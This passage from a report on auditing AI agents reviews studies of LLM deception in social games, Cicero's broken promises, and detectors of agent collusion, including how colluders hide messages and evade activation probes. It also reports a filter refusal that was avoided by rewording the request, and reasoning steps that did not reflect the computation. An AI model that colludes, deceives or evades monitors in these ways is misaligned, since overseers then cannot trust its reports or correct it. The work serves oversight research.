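In the same-model games, all 21 models had negative averages, from −0.167 to −0.005. Impostors were typically under more suspicion after a meeting than before it, yet they won about a quarter of the games. Their win rate rose from 6.5% when one impostor faced four crewmates to 54.4% when two did.

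Win rates are therefore a poor measure of how well a model deceives. In the mixed games, a model's rating as a crewmate had a correlation of 0.81 with its detection accuracy. Its rating as an impostor had a correlation of only 0.22 with its deceptive efficacy, which could easily be chance. Two more sophisticated rating systems gave much the same result. An impostor that persuades three crewmates not to vote and one that kills twice early on and hardly speaks can end up with the same rating. Even objective-viability, which for impostors combines kills and survival, had a correlation of only 0.47 with the rating.

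The models may be capable of deception despite their negative scores, because the measure covers the whole meeting, including what other players say. If a crewmate's testimony would have raised suspicion of the impostor from 0.3 to 0.7 and the impostor's lie held it to 0.4, the lie worked well but the score is still −0.1. Listeners also had help that human audiences rarely have, because the program checked players' claims about where they had been against its logs and inserted "LIE DETECTED" into listeners' prompts when it found a contradiction.

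Mirakhor next asked whether crewmates' stated beliefs were calibrated. For example, of the players they gave a 0.7 probability of being an impostor, about 70% should be impostors. Mirakhor sorted the probabilities crewmates gave after discussion into 15 equal ranges and compared the average probability in each range with the actual share of impostors. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each range. In the mixed games, it was between 0.005 and 0.018 for each model's stated beliefs.

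Those figures are less impressive than they look, because Mirakhor estimates that a player that gave everybody the same probability would score about 0.022. If one player in four is an impostor, a crewmate that always answers 25% is perfectly calibrated but has detected nobody. In the seven-player game with two impostors, the models' detection scores averaged 0.776, where 1 is perfect. Giving each of the other six players a probability of one third would score 0.778 at the start of the game. The comparison is rough because deaths change the odds later, but it casts doubt on Mirakhor's claim that detection is "solved". The models did better in the five-player game with one impostor, scoring 0.871, where giving each of the other four players a probability of one quarter would score 0.813.

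Calibration was worse in the same-model games, where the error for individual models rose to between 0.05 and 0.11 for stated beliefs and between 0.22 and 0.42 for the next-word readings. Mirakhor attributes this to the smaller samples, but these contained up to 9,000 predictions per model, so chance alone is unlikely to explain errors that large. Mirakhor ran these checks only on crewmates, who gain nothing by misreporting their suspicions, so an auditor cannot tell from the results whether an impostor's stated beliefs are honest.

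The benchmark does offer useful evidence on the format of records. Agents referred to rooms they had never visited at a rate of 59.8% per meeting when they had no memory and 64.5% when they kept free-form notes. The rate fell to 7.8% when they had to fill in a ledger of at most 80 words with fixed slots, which the program saved and showed them again. An impostor's ledger had a slot for its "deception goal", including the room it would claim to have been in, the player it wanted to frame and its next intended victim. That is nearly everything an auditor would want to know, but the impostor had no reason to leave the slot blank, because nothing it wrote there could get it caught.

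### Misleading without lying

In a smaller study of what impostors say, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. They had Google's Gemini label each utterance by its speech act, such as giving a directive or asserting a fact. About 98% were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Impostors asserted facts in 1.7% of their utterances, compared with 0.5% for crewmates.

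Gemini also labelled the deception by type. Equivocation, or vague talk that misleads without being strictly false, made up 91.2% of deceptive utterances. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, but no type of deception reliably predicted who won.

Milkowski and Weninger analysed words and Mirakhor analysed beliefs, and both found that deceptive talk did little to explain who won. Impostors won most of Milkowski and Weninger's Llama games but only about a quarter of Mirakhor's same-model games. Mirakhor used other models and gave both sides more help. The program offered each impostor three lies that fitted the map, and a filter rejected statements that gave the impostor away. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' utterances contained a false alibi, compared with 17.8%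 without it. The vagueness of the Llama impostors may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that it may also come from safety training that penalises overt lies but not ambiguity.

The labels also need some caution, because the two human coders agreed on 73% of a sample of 50 utterances, and the wording alone cannot show what a speaker knew. For example, a killer who says "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" is being evasive, but a crewmate who says the same thing may be telling the whole truth.

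Most tests of deception would miss this kind of talk. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test whether models state falsehoods. Only nine test whether models leave out something important, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. In the glove auction, the selling agent might have written, "A box sold for over 80 last winter." If that sale happened during a shortage, a fact-checker would pass the message, and the bidders would still overpay. An honest entry by the selling agent would expose the trick by showing that the agent expected a winning bid of 60 and wanted the bidders to expect 80.

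The selling agent may not write an honest entry, so the auditor will also want to know what happened to the bidders' beliefs. This can be hard to judge from an agent's free-form reasoning. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), 150 agents try to cross a simplified New York while 100 others, whose identities are hidden, try to steer them past billboards. Three AI judges read the travellers' routes and internal reasoning. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.648 on whether a traveller was pursuing its goal but only 0.204 on whether it had resisted manipulation.

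Manipulation is difficult to detect partly because it can build up over many conversations. The travellers refused more than 90% of suggestions to go straight to a billboard, yet even in the safest round of training about 71% of them eventually passed one. A log full of refusals could therefore belong to an agent that had been misled. It would help if agents recorded a probability before and after important messages, as Mirakhor did. If North's estimate of the winning bid jumped from 60 to 80 right after a message from the selling agent, the auditor would know which message to investigate.

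### An investigator's record

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example of a record, based on the game Avalon. In its version, three of the five players are good and two are evil, and only the evil players know who is on which side. Each round, a small team goes on a quest. Its members secretly choose to pass or fail the quest, which fails if even one of them chooses fail. Good players always choose pass. The players then discuss the result, and one good player, the Investigator, writes a record.

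For each of the other four players, the Investigator explains the player's behaviour first as if the player were good and then as if the player were evil, and rates its suspicion from minimal to extreme. It also records what it thinks the player believes. If its suspicion is strong or extreme, it adds a second-order belief about what the player wants others to think. Finally, it records what it will say aloud and whom it accuses. In one game, after a two-person quest fails, the Investigator strongly suspects one of the two members and infers that this player expects ambiguity to delay an accusation.

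Language models wrote nearly all the dialogue and the reference records for 250 games whose results the researchers had fixed in advance. By the end, the reference records named both evil players and nobody else in 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Quest results alone identified the pair in only 12 games, so the records drew much of their accuracy from the dialogue. The 93.2% figure may slightly overstate the records' accuracy, because the AI judge that chose between two candidate records knew the true roles and used them to break ties. But two people who did not know the roles agreed with the judge's choices at least 96% of the time.

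Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write such records. They trained it on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. One version wrote only the record, and another also labelled the tactic each player was using, such as a half-truth or a reverse accusation. The table shows how often each version named both evil players and nobody else.

| Training | Record only | Record and tactics |
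|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 48% |
| Original rewards | 33% | 48% |
| Revised rewards | 64% | 72% |

The original rewards mostly checked the record's form, such as whether it contained both explanations for every player and a valid level of suspicion. A model could earn full marks on several of these rewards without working out who was evil, and the record-only version ended up accusing about three players per round even though there were always two culprits. The revised rewards checked whether the model's judgement of each player was right and whether it suspected the evil players more than the good ones. This change roughly doubled the record-only version's success rate.

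These results don't show whether recording nested beliefs improves detection, because every trained version recorded them. The reward for these entries was also the same in both sets. It checked that first-order beliefs were present and that second-order beliefs appeared only for strongly suspected players, but never whether any were true. Researchers could test the effect by training a version that records levels of suspicion but not nested beliefs. The weak performance of the original rewards is more useful to regulators, since an inspector who only checks that every field is filled in would be applying much the same test.

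The best detector, a small model, solved 18 of the 25 test games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. Luck could easily account for a gap of two games, and the small model, unlike the others, had trained on games from the same generator. Still, it is encouraging that a model this small can compete with far larger ones on a narrow task. Each full training run took about 25 to 35 hours on a single graphics processor, so an auditor could realistically train a specialist model for one kind of market.

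Claude initially refused to continue in 16 of the 25 games because its provider's system had classified the request for a "reasoning trace" as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. Claude completed every round after the researchers replaced such phrases with words like "report". A regulator that prescribes the exact wording of a record could cause the same refusals.

An agent that rereads its own mistaken entry about a competitor may well also base later entries on the mistake. The best detector solved 23 games when it received the reference records from earlier rounds, but 18 when it used its own. Some of that gap comes from the reference records revealing the answer, since copying the previous round's accusations would solve 18 games without any model.

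The researchers also tried the detectors on 20 games played by people. They scored each round with F1, which combines the share of accused players who were evil and the share of evil players who were accused, with 1 as a perfect score. The untrained model scored 0.43 or 0.46, depending on the prompt, and the trained versions scored between 0.53 and 0.60, mainly because they found more of the evil players. The final verdicts did not improve as clearly. The detector that did best on the artificial games named exactly the right pair in 7 of the 20 games, while the untrained model with the simpler prompt did so in 8. An auditor could use such a detector to decide which conversations to read, but should not treat its final accusation as a finding.

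All of these records belong to the Investigator, an honest player with every reason to get the answer right. The equivalent in the glove auction would be North writing that the selling agent "wants me to expect a winning bid near 80 because it earns more if I bid high". Such an entry could help the auditor even if the selling agent didn't cooperate. AVCORP contains no records written by evil players, so it doesn't show whether the selling agent would describe its own plan truthfully.

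### Cicero's plans and promises

In an older system, the agent whose honesty was in question did represent the other agents explicitly. This was Cicero, an AI that Meta presented in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. The rules don't enforce promises. Cicero predicted what each player would do, chose its own moves based on these predictions, and used the resulting plan to guide its messages. Its predictions about the other players were therefore separate from what it told them.

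Cicero's explicit plans made its honesty easier to check. Suppose Cicero, playing France in Diplomacy, promises England that it will stay out of the English Channel, then moves there. If its plan already included that move when it sent the message, the promise was a lie. If Cicero changed the plan afterwards, it broke a sincere promise. The messages and moves are the same in both cases, and only a plan with a reliable timestamp distinguishes them.

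Meta's team tried to make Cicero's messages match its plans and described Cicero as largely honest. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Park and colleagues disputed this, citing games in which Cicero betrayed allies and made commitments it did not intend to keep. In one game, it planned an attack on England with Germany while assuring England of its support. Shi and colleagues agree with Park's group, listing Cicero's "premeditated betrayals" as strategic deception. Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. A message to England can match everything Cicero plans to do this turn and still mislead by leaving out its agreement with Germany, so an auditor would have to compare the message with the whole plan.

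### Do better models of others make better liars?

A rule that rewards good records of other agents' beliefs may encourage developers to build agents that are better at deceiving them. Ding and colleagues found a similar effect in three-year-olds who had been unable to lie (*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, 2015). They tested the children with a game of hide-and-seek in which a child could gain by lying to an experimenter about where a sticker was (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2024). Children trained in concepts such as belief and knowledge began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. Those trained in physical concepts instead were significantly less likely to deceive.

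*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* describes a simulated buyer and seller that could reason about each other's reasoning and sought only their own reward. The buyer learned to disguise its preferences through its actions, and the seller learned to distrust what those actions seemed to show. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, Sarkadi simulated societies of deceivers and investigators and found that deception drove the emergence of higher levels of theory of mind. When a deceiver anticipates how an investigator reasons, the investigator has to take that into account to catch it, which gives the deceiver a reason to anticipate the investigator's new reasoning as well.

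Such a race could put auditors at a disadvantage. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that an agent cannot accurately infer the intentions of another that reasons at more levels than it does. The paper proposes looking for anomalies. If North finds that a bidder's behaviour fits none of the explanations it can consider, it can become more cautious and alert a person, even without knowing what the bidder is doing.

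The objection has less force against a rule that only makes agents write down beliefs they already hold. Such a rule need not involve any training like the lessons given to the children in Ding's study. The distinction is imperfect because the bomb-disposal agents in Li and Chong's experiment performed better when they kept notes, and developers required to file accurate entries may train their models to produce them. Saad and colleagues tried to limit the risk by including only the Investigator's reasoning in their data, with no plans for deceiving anyone. They admit that a model could still learn to imitate the deceptive statements the data contains.

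Mirakhor's results give some grounds for optimism. Among the open models in the same-model games, average detection accuracy rose from about 0.80 for those with 3 or 4 billion parameters to 0.83 for those with 26 to 70 billion. Deceptive efficacy fell from −0.05 to −0.10, so the larger impostors attracted more suspicion. They also faced larger and more perceptive crewmates, but Mirakhor reports that detection still improved with size, and deception did not, when different models played each other. Since the program was helping to expose lies, these results are weak evidence about markets without such help.

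Research on children also suggests that understanding minds is less closely linked to lying than Ding's result might imply. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) followed 97 children and found that their understanding of false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed. Their understanding of other people's desires and of how people come to know things did, as did their ability to hold back an impulse. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), children who understood false beliefs better also told more lies to help somebody else. The same skill can serve different goals, so developers and operators need to pay attention to what their agents gain by deceiving.

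Changing how a model represents others may also make it less likely to deceive. In 2024 Carauleanu and colleagues proposed a method called self-other overlap, which trains a model to have similar internal activity when it processes statements about itself and matching statements about someone else. The idea is that deception depends on treating the two differently, since a deceiver has to keep what it knows separate from what it wants the other to believe. In one test, a model had to recommend a room to a would-be burglar and could protect a valuable object by recommending the wrong one. After this training, the share of deceptive answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 73.6% to 17.2%.

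Many people would want a model to lie to a burglar, so the test measures a general tendency to deceive, not to do harm. The method may also make a model's records of other agents' goals less accurate. Models playing the word game Decrypto already tended to assume that an eavesdropper knew what they knew, and a model that represents others as more like itself might make that mistake more often. A developer who uses the method should test whether the model can still describe someone whose knowledge or aims differ from its own.

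Regulators can reduce the risk further by controlling who reads the records. If the selling agent could see North's entries, it would learn that North expected a shortage and could tailor its next message to that fear. Operators should therefore never add a bidder's private beliefs to the market's shared data. During a negotiation, they should show an agent's entries only to the auditor and, if needed, to the agent that wrote them.

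## Experiments on collusion

An auditor who suspects that one agent deceived another can compare the two agents' records, because the deceived agent has no reason to cover up the lie. But colluding agents can agree on what to write, so their records may match and both be false. The auditor then needs other evidence, and can look for it in the agents' actions, their messages and the activity inside their networks. Experiments published in 2026 cover all three. The agents in these experiments weren't asked to keep a record of one another's goals, but the results suggest what such a record could add.

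### Measuring what a coalition costs

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to audit teams of agents for collusion. In its tasks, every combination of choices has a known score, so the best possible result is also known. In one task, six agents share out software tickets, which are small jobs such as writing or testing a feature. Each agent claims at most one ticket. The team earns points for every ticket claimed, and more for urgent ones. It loses points when agents claim tickets they are bad at or have no time for, or when two agents claim the same ticket.

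As an example of the calculation, the table gives the points each agent in an invented team of three would earn for each ticket. An agent loses 10 points if it claims a ticket that another agent has also claimed.

| Agent | Review | Test | Build | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Green | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The team does best when Green reviews, Red tests and Blue builds, which earns 20 points. Suppose Red and Blue privately agree that Red will take the review, and then tell Green that the test is taken too. Green settles for the documentation, and the team earns 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 points. The overall regret is 6 points, or 30% of the best possible score.

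Overall regret measures the damage but not who suffered it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate a regret for each agent *i*:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - r_i(x)$$

Here r_i is the agent's own points, x is what everyone chose, and x_{-i} is what the others chose, which stays fixed while the agent considers its alternatives. Green earned 1 point and could have earned 4 from the test, so its regret is 3. Red and Blue could not have gained by switching, so their regret is 0. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it, which is 3 here.

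The two measures can lead to different conclusions. The coalition advantage leaves out the 3 points the team lost when Red took the review from Green, because it treats Red's choice as given. In a hospital task, where agents scheduled patients and moved supplies, some coalitions had instructions to favour themselves quietly. When such a coalition included the agent that controlled the central stockpile, it gained an advantage while overall regret stayed near its normal level. Saboteurs who didn't care about their own results raised overall regret sharply and made their own results worse. Coalitions without the stockpile agent often failed, so an auditor with little time should probably start with the agents that control shared resources.

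Neither number proves collusion, because every figure in the example would be the same if Green had merely misread a message and believed that the test was taken. Nakamura and colleagues can separate the two explanations because they run the same task with and without a private channel between two of the agents, but an auditor of a single real run has no such comparison.

A record of how each agent models the others could help auditors here. If Red's entry on Green reads "thinks the test is taken", and Red knew that the test was free, then Red left uncorrected a mistake that benefited it. A colluding Red would more likely write "prefers documentation", which makes Green's loss look innocent. But Green would cite Red's message about the test as evidence in its own entry, since it has no reason to protect Red.

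The method also needs a shared objective that somebody can score. Rival bidders in a glove auction don't have one, so an auditor would first have to estimate what each would have bid without an agreement.

### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues next tested whether agents collude when nobody suggests it. They gave two randomly chosen agents in the ticket task a private channel, described it in the same way as the public one, and left the instructions unchanged. They ran 19 models ten times with the channel and ten times without it. An AI judge rated the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

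The private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for this result, in which agents with a private channel talked more like colluders but did not reliably gain from it.

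Kimi-K2 agents did this often. In one private exchange, an agent planned to claim a ticket publicly so that a colleague would have to switch to another. The researchers found that colluders passed up better tickets that were still free on their turns, so Kimi's coalitions didn't fail only because other agents had already taken the good ones. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and action.

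Some models may instead gain an advantage without much more collusive talk. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times in each condition, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 but the judge's collusion rating by only 0.13. They chose this model because its advantage looked high in the first round of tests, so the estimate of its advantage is probably too large, and the confidence interval nearly includes zero. Still, across all 19 models, the rise in collusive talk was not clearly related to the rise in advantage.

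An auditor who reads only messages will therefore flag some agents that did no harm and may miss others that did. The judge seems reasonably good, since on 36 transcripts it agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single human rater did.

If an agent's record included a prediction of what the other agent would do, an auditor could more easily recognise collusion that was planned but not carried out. For example, if Red writes "Blue will claim the build and leave me the review", the auditor can check both claims against the tickets the agents took. A plan that neither agent followed still deserves attention, since the next one might work, but the operator has no effects to undo.

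### When nobody argues for it in public

Colluders may be fairly easy to catch if the operator can read their private channel. Nakamura and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini agents to form a coalition and had another copy of the model read their private messages and report any coalition planning to the whole team. Across 40 pairs of runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

But agents can use a channel the operator doesn't know about, or hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which leaves the auditor with only the public conversation. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) measured how much evidence of collusion such a conversation contains. The study simulated committees of three to eight agents, all running on the open model Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence supported.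 In 1,000 episodes, some members secretly received a motive and an instruction to steer the vote to the other option without being noticed. If at least two members received the instruction, they could also talk privately. The researchers counted an episode as a success if all the instructed members voted for the target option, which happened in 412 of these episodes.

In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's figures imply that about 14% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 78% of those in which a colluder publicly did.

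Public arguments are poor evidence of collusion, though, because honest members sometimes argue for the same option. Mohsin and Rahman labelled the position each member took in every round and trained a classifier on these labels. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 5% of attempts. Their other text monitors, which could also pick up on wording and tone, caught between 10% and 25%, so the classifier's result is not quite the upper bound they take it to be on what anyone could learn from the public discussion.

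An honest member that kept a record of its colleagues would be in the same position as these monitors. If a colluder says nothing suspicious in public, an honest member's entry on that colluder will contain nothing suspicious either. Requiring records from everyone would help in these cases only if a member that had seen the private proposal recorded it truthfully.

### Five ways to read a group

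Some researchers have therefore examined agents' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called NARCBench. They began with committees of four agents, two of which could secretly agree in advance to push the worse of two options. They trained a probe on the agents' internal activity to score each agent, with higher scores for activity that looks more like a colluder's.

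A group can be suspicious in several ways, so the researchers tried five ways to combine the evidence. Suppose the four agents score 2.4, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1.

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.4. It works if at least one colluder stands out.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the bottom two scores from the average of the top two, which gives 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0. It looks for a pair that stands apart from the rest.
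- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the scores' variance, range, average and split into a small classifier, which learns how much weight to give each.
- Sorted Concatenation lines up the agents' full internal activity, from the highest-scoring agent to the lowest, and trains a classifier on a compressed version of the whole.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores. It measures how similar each pair of agents is in its internal activity and averages over all six pairs, on the theory that exchanging hidden signals changes how agents process a shared conversation.

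The researchers trained everything on the committees and then applied it to other situations without retraining. One was a blackjack game in which an agent tracked the cards and secretly told a partner when to raise its bets. The others were six kinds of sabotage and manipulation, including approving bad code, inflating a share price and slanting a research report. The table gives AUROCs for two of the four models tested, with Qwen3-32B first and Llama-3.1-70B second.

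| Method | Committees | Blackjack | Average of the six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| Deception Split | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.92 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| Activation Alignment | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.73 |

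The blackjack results are impressive because monitors that read the players' conversation did so badly. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

No method was best on every task. With Qwen, four of the five methods caught sabotaged code reviews almost perfectly, but Activation Alignment scored 0.39. Sorted Concatenation did best on share-price manipulation, at 0.99, while Deception Split scored 0.83. When agents sabotaged the automated system that tests and releases software, Deception Split scored 0.73 and Peak Suspicion scored 0.32, meaning Peak Suspicion usually gave honest groups higher suspicion scores than colluding ones. With Llama, all five methods did much better on that task but did poorly when agents planted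 false documents in a database. Each kind of sabotage had at most six colluding and six honest runs, so a few unusual runs could change these rankings.

The scores are also less useful in practice than they look. For Llama, the best method on the six kinds of sabotage caught only 38% of colluding groups at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman point out that with at most 36 honest runs to test against, a 1% rate can only mean no false alarms.

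All of these colluders were told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried their methods on pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work. A software bug cut the agents' messages short, so neither could properly check what the other had done, yet at least one agent behaved collusively in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than guessing. The agents stated their reasons for colluding in only two of the 229 rounds. The researchers don't know how many of the rest were deliberate and how many were poor judgement.

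An honest entry on the partner would help to show whether the agent judged poorly or made a deal. "Has probably finished the work, though I can't see all of it" would indicate poor judgement, while "will approve mine if I approve theirs" would indicate a deal. A probe's score cannot distinguish these explanations, because it is a single number that doesn't show what the agent expected from its partner.

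### Agents that refused

A probe trained to find colluders might flag an agent that was privately offered a secret deal and turned it down, because the agent's network still processed the offer. In NARCBench's committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, without detecting anything about what the agent had decided.

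Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that refused to collude. These agents got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had "decided not to go along with it", and they turned the proposal down in private. The researchers also included agents that used a private channel for an honest purpose, agents that openly preferred the target option, and committees whose chair publicly favoured it because of its cost. In total, they had 1,900 episodes without collusion to compare with the 1,000 attempts at collusion.

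Mohsin and Rahman first had to fix a simpler flaw, which is that a monitor examining an episode after the vote already has access to the result. A rule that only checked for any vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion after the vote, but could detect nothing before it. Two AI judges' scores fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Counting only successful attempts makes the problem worse, because success means that the colluders voted for the target. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every attempt, successful or not, before the vote.

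On this fairer test, the NARCBench method did about as well as guessing at distinguishing colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of the honest agents with a private channel, but only 19% of ordinary agents. If ten agents received a collusive proposal and two accepted, about four in five of those it flagged would be agents that had refused.

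Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, using refusers and the other innocent groups as examples of what not to flag. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But the two groups' prompts still differed by the note about refusing, and the probe might have been detecting that difference instead of collusion.

To find out how much the probe relied on the text in the prompt, the researchers ran the agents' messages through the network again without the instruction, the private conversation or the note. The only remaining difference was what the agents had said in public. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In three repetitions, one on a code-review task and two with other models, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe's success therefore came mostly, though not entirely, from the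 text in the prompt.

A prompt with its instruction cut out is unlike anything in the probe's training, so the probe's results on such prompts may be unreliable. This is less of a worry because the probe also flagged 59% of episodes in which agents were given the collusion instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders did act. The probe had the full prompt in both cases, so missing text cannot explain why it flagged so many inactive agents.

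An instruction detector is still useful against outside attackers. An operator that writes its agents' prompts can search them for instructions to collude, but it may not see an instruction that an attacker has slipped into a document or a message. The probe detected the instruction even in new wordings, usually in the same round that it arrived. The operator should treat a detection as a sign that somebody has proposed collusion, and then find out which agents accepted.

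### Looking for the decision

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe that could not rely on the instruction, because every agent had the same prompt. They gave the agents the collusion instruction and the invitation, told them that the choice was theirs, and trained the probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. On new cases, it did so with an AUROC of 0.98. On the original colluders and refusers, with the instruction removed, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the other probe.

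Agents' internal activity therefore contains some information about what they have decided, but not yet enough for a good alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts. Its worst mistakes were flagging honest agents that had privately agreed on something innocent. Training on more examples of agents that joined in didn't help.

An agent might also have a collusive goal without being instructed to collude. To imitate this, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction deleted, so that the goal was in the model's weights. They fine-tuned a second copy on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated in private. In a pilot on new cases, where every agent received the same honest prompt, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe that had relied heavily on instructions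 distinguished the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe scored 0.93. Both probes also worked on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target.

The first probe therefore responds to more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman think it mostly detects an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. An experiment on the colluders' internal activity fits this interpretation. When the researchers erased the direction the probe detects while the colluders were writing, the success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the probe's direction to refusers did not make them collude. The network seems to use this information when it colludes, but the information alone is not enough to make an agent take part.

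The result on trained-in goals comes from only ten cases and one pair of fine-tuned copies, and the probe may have reacted to a trace of the colluders' writing style instead of their goal. The alarm threshold also didn't carry over from the original committees. The first probe, set for 1% false alarms on those committees, flagged every group with the trained-in goal but also 21% of groups with the honest copy. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. When Mohsin and Rahman tried their main probe on another team's examples of agents that had started colluding without instructions, it did no better than guessing. A simple word-counting program scored 0.89 on those examples because the agents discussed their scheme openly.

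Colluders that know about a probe are harder to catch. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when every agent learned that a monitor was reading its internal activity, and to 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the probe's threshold restored much of the lost recall. Nobody in these experiments trained agents to evade the probe, which would be a tougher test.

### What a record of a proposal should contain

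A written record could easily have the same flaw as the probes. Suppose that before the glove auction, Clinic privately proposes that North stay out this week and Clinic stay out next week. An honest entry on Clinic would list the same goal whether North agrees or refuses.

| Field | If North refused | If North agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent | Clinic | Clinic |
| Supposed goal | Take turns winning so that both pay less | Take turns winning so that both pay less |
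| Supposed beliefs | North will compete as usual | North will bid no more than 50 |
| Evidence | Clinic's proposal; North's refusal | Clinic's proposal; North's acceptance |
| Action that follows | Bid 57 | Bid 50 |

The goal in the second row is Clinic's, so it shows that North knew about the scheme, but not that North joined it. An auditor who flagged every record that mentioned collusion would make the same mistake as AcMAS, and would accuse agents that refused to collude nearly as often as agents that colluded.

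The rows on beliefs, evidence and action are more useful, because an agreement depends on what each side expects of the other. If North writes that Clinic expects it to stay at or below 50, and then bids 50, the auditor has good reason to suspect an agreement. Clinic's own entry on North should show the same expectation. A low bid alone would be weaker evidence, since North might have enough gloves. North might also accept the proposal and then bid 57, like the agents that agreed to collude but didn't act on it. A rule should therefore require an agent that receives such a proposal to record its reply separately from the other agent's goal, and the auditor should compare both records with the bid.

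Operators also need to be careful not to penalize agents for making these entries. An agent that refused a deal is probably an auditor's best source of evidence, because it saw the private proposal and has no reason to hide it. If its entry leads to an investigation of North instead of Clinic, or to North's suspension, North's developer will have an incentive to make the next version omit such proposals. It would be better to treat the entry as a report, and to reserve suspicion for an agent that recorded nothing when the channel's logs or another agent's record show that it received a proposal.

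Mohsin and Rahman's committees would be a good setting for testing these records. Researchers could make every member keep one and collect the entries before the vote. They could then measure how well an auditor, with and without the entries, distinguishes colluders from agents that refused to collude and from agents with honest private arrangements. Committees in which some members agree to collude and others refuse would be the most informative, because they would show how often one honest member is enough to expose the colluders.

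## Whether a stated model is the one that drives the agent's actions

If North writes that Clinic expects it to bid no more than 50 and then bids 50, the entry may be the reason for the bid, or North may have chosen 50 for some other reason and written the entry to match. An auditor who uses records to tell an agent that colluded from one that refused assumes that both acted on what they wrote. That assumption can fail in at least three ways.

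An agent may write the record after it has decided. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, a hard mathematics problem and a wrong hint. Claude wrote convincing steps that led to the hinted result, but the researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had not done the calculation. North could similarly settle on a bid of 82 because of the selling agent's message, then come up with a competing hospital to explain it. Making North fill in the form before it bids is sensible but doesn't rule this out, because a network can settle on an answer before it writes the first word.

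An agent may also hold more than one model of another agent. A driver may say that the car at the junction will stop, but brake anyway. North's network might likewise output "competing hospital" for bidder 17 on a form, while its bid depends on a different, unrecorded estimate.

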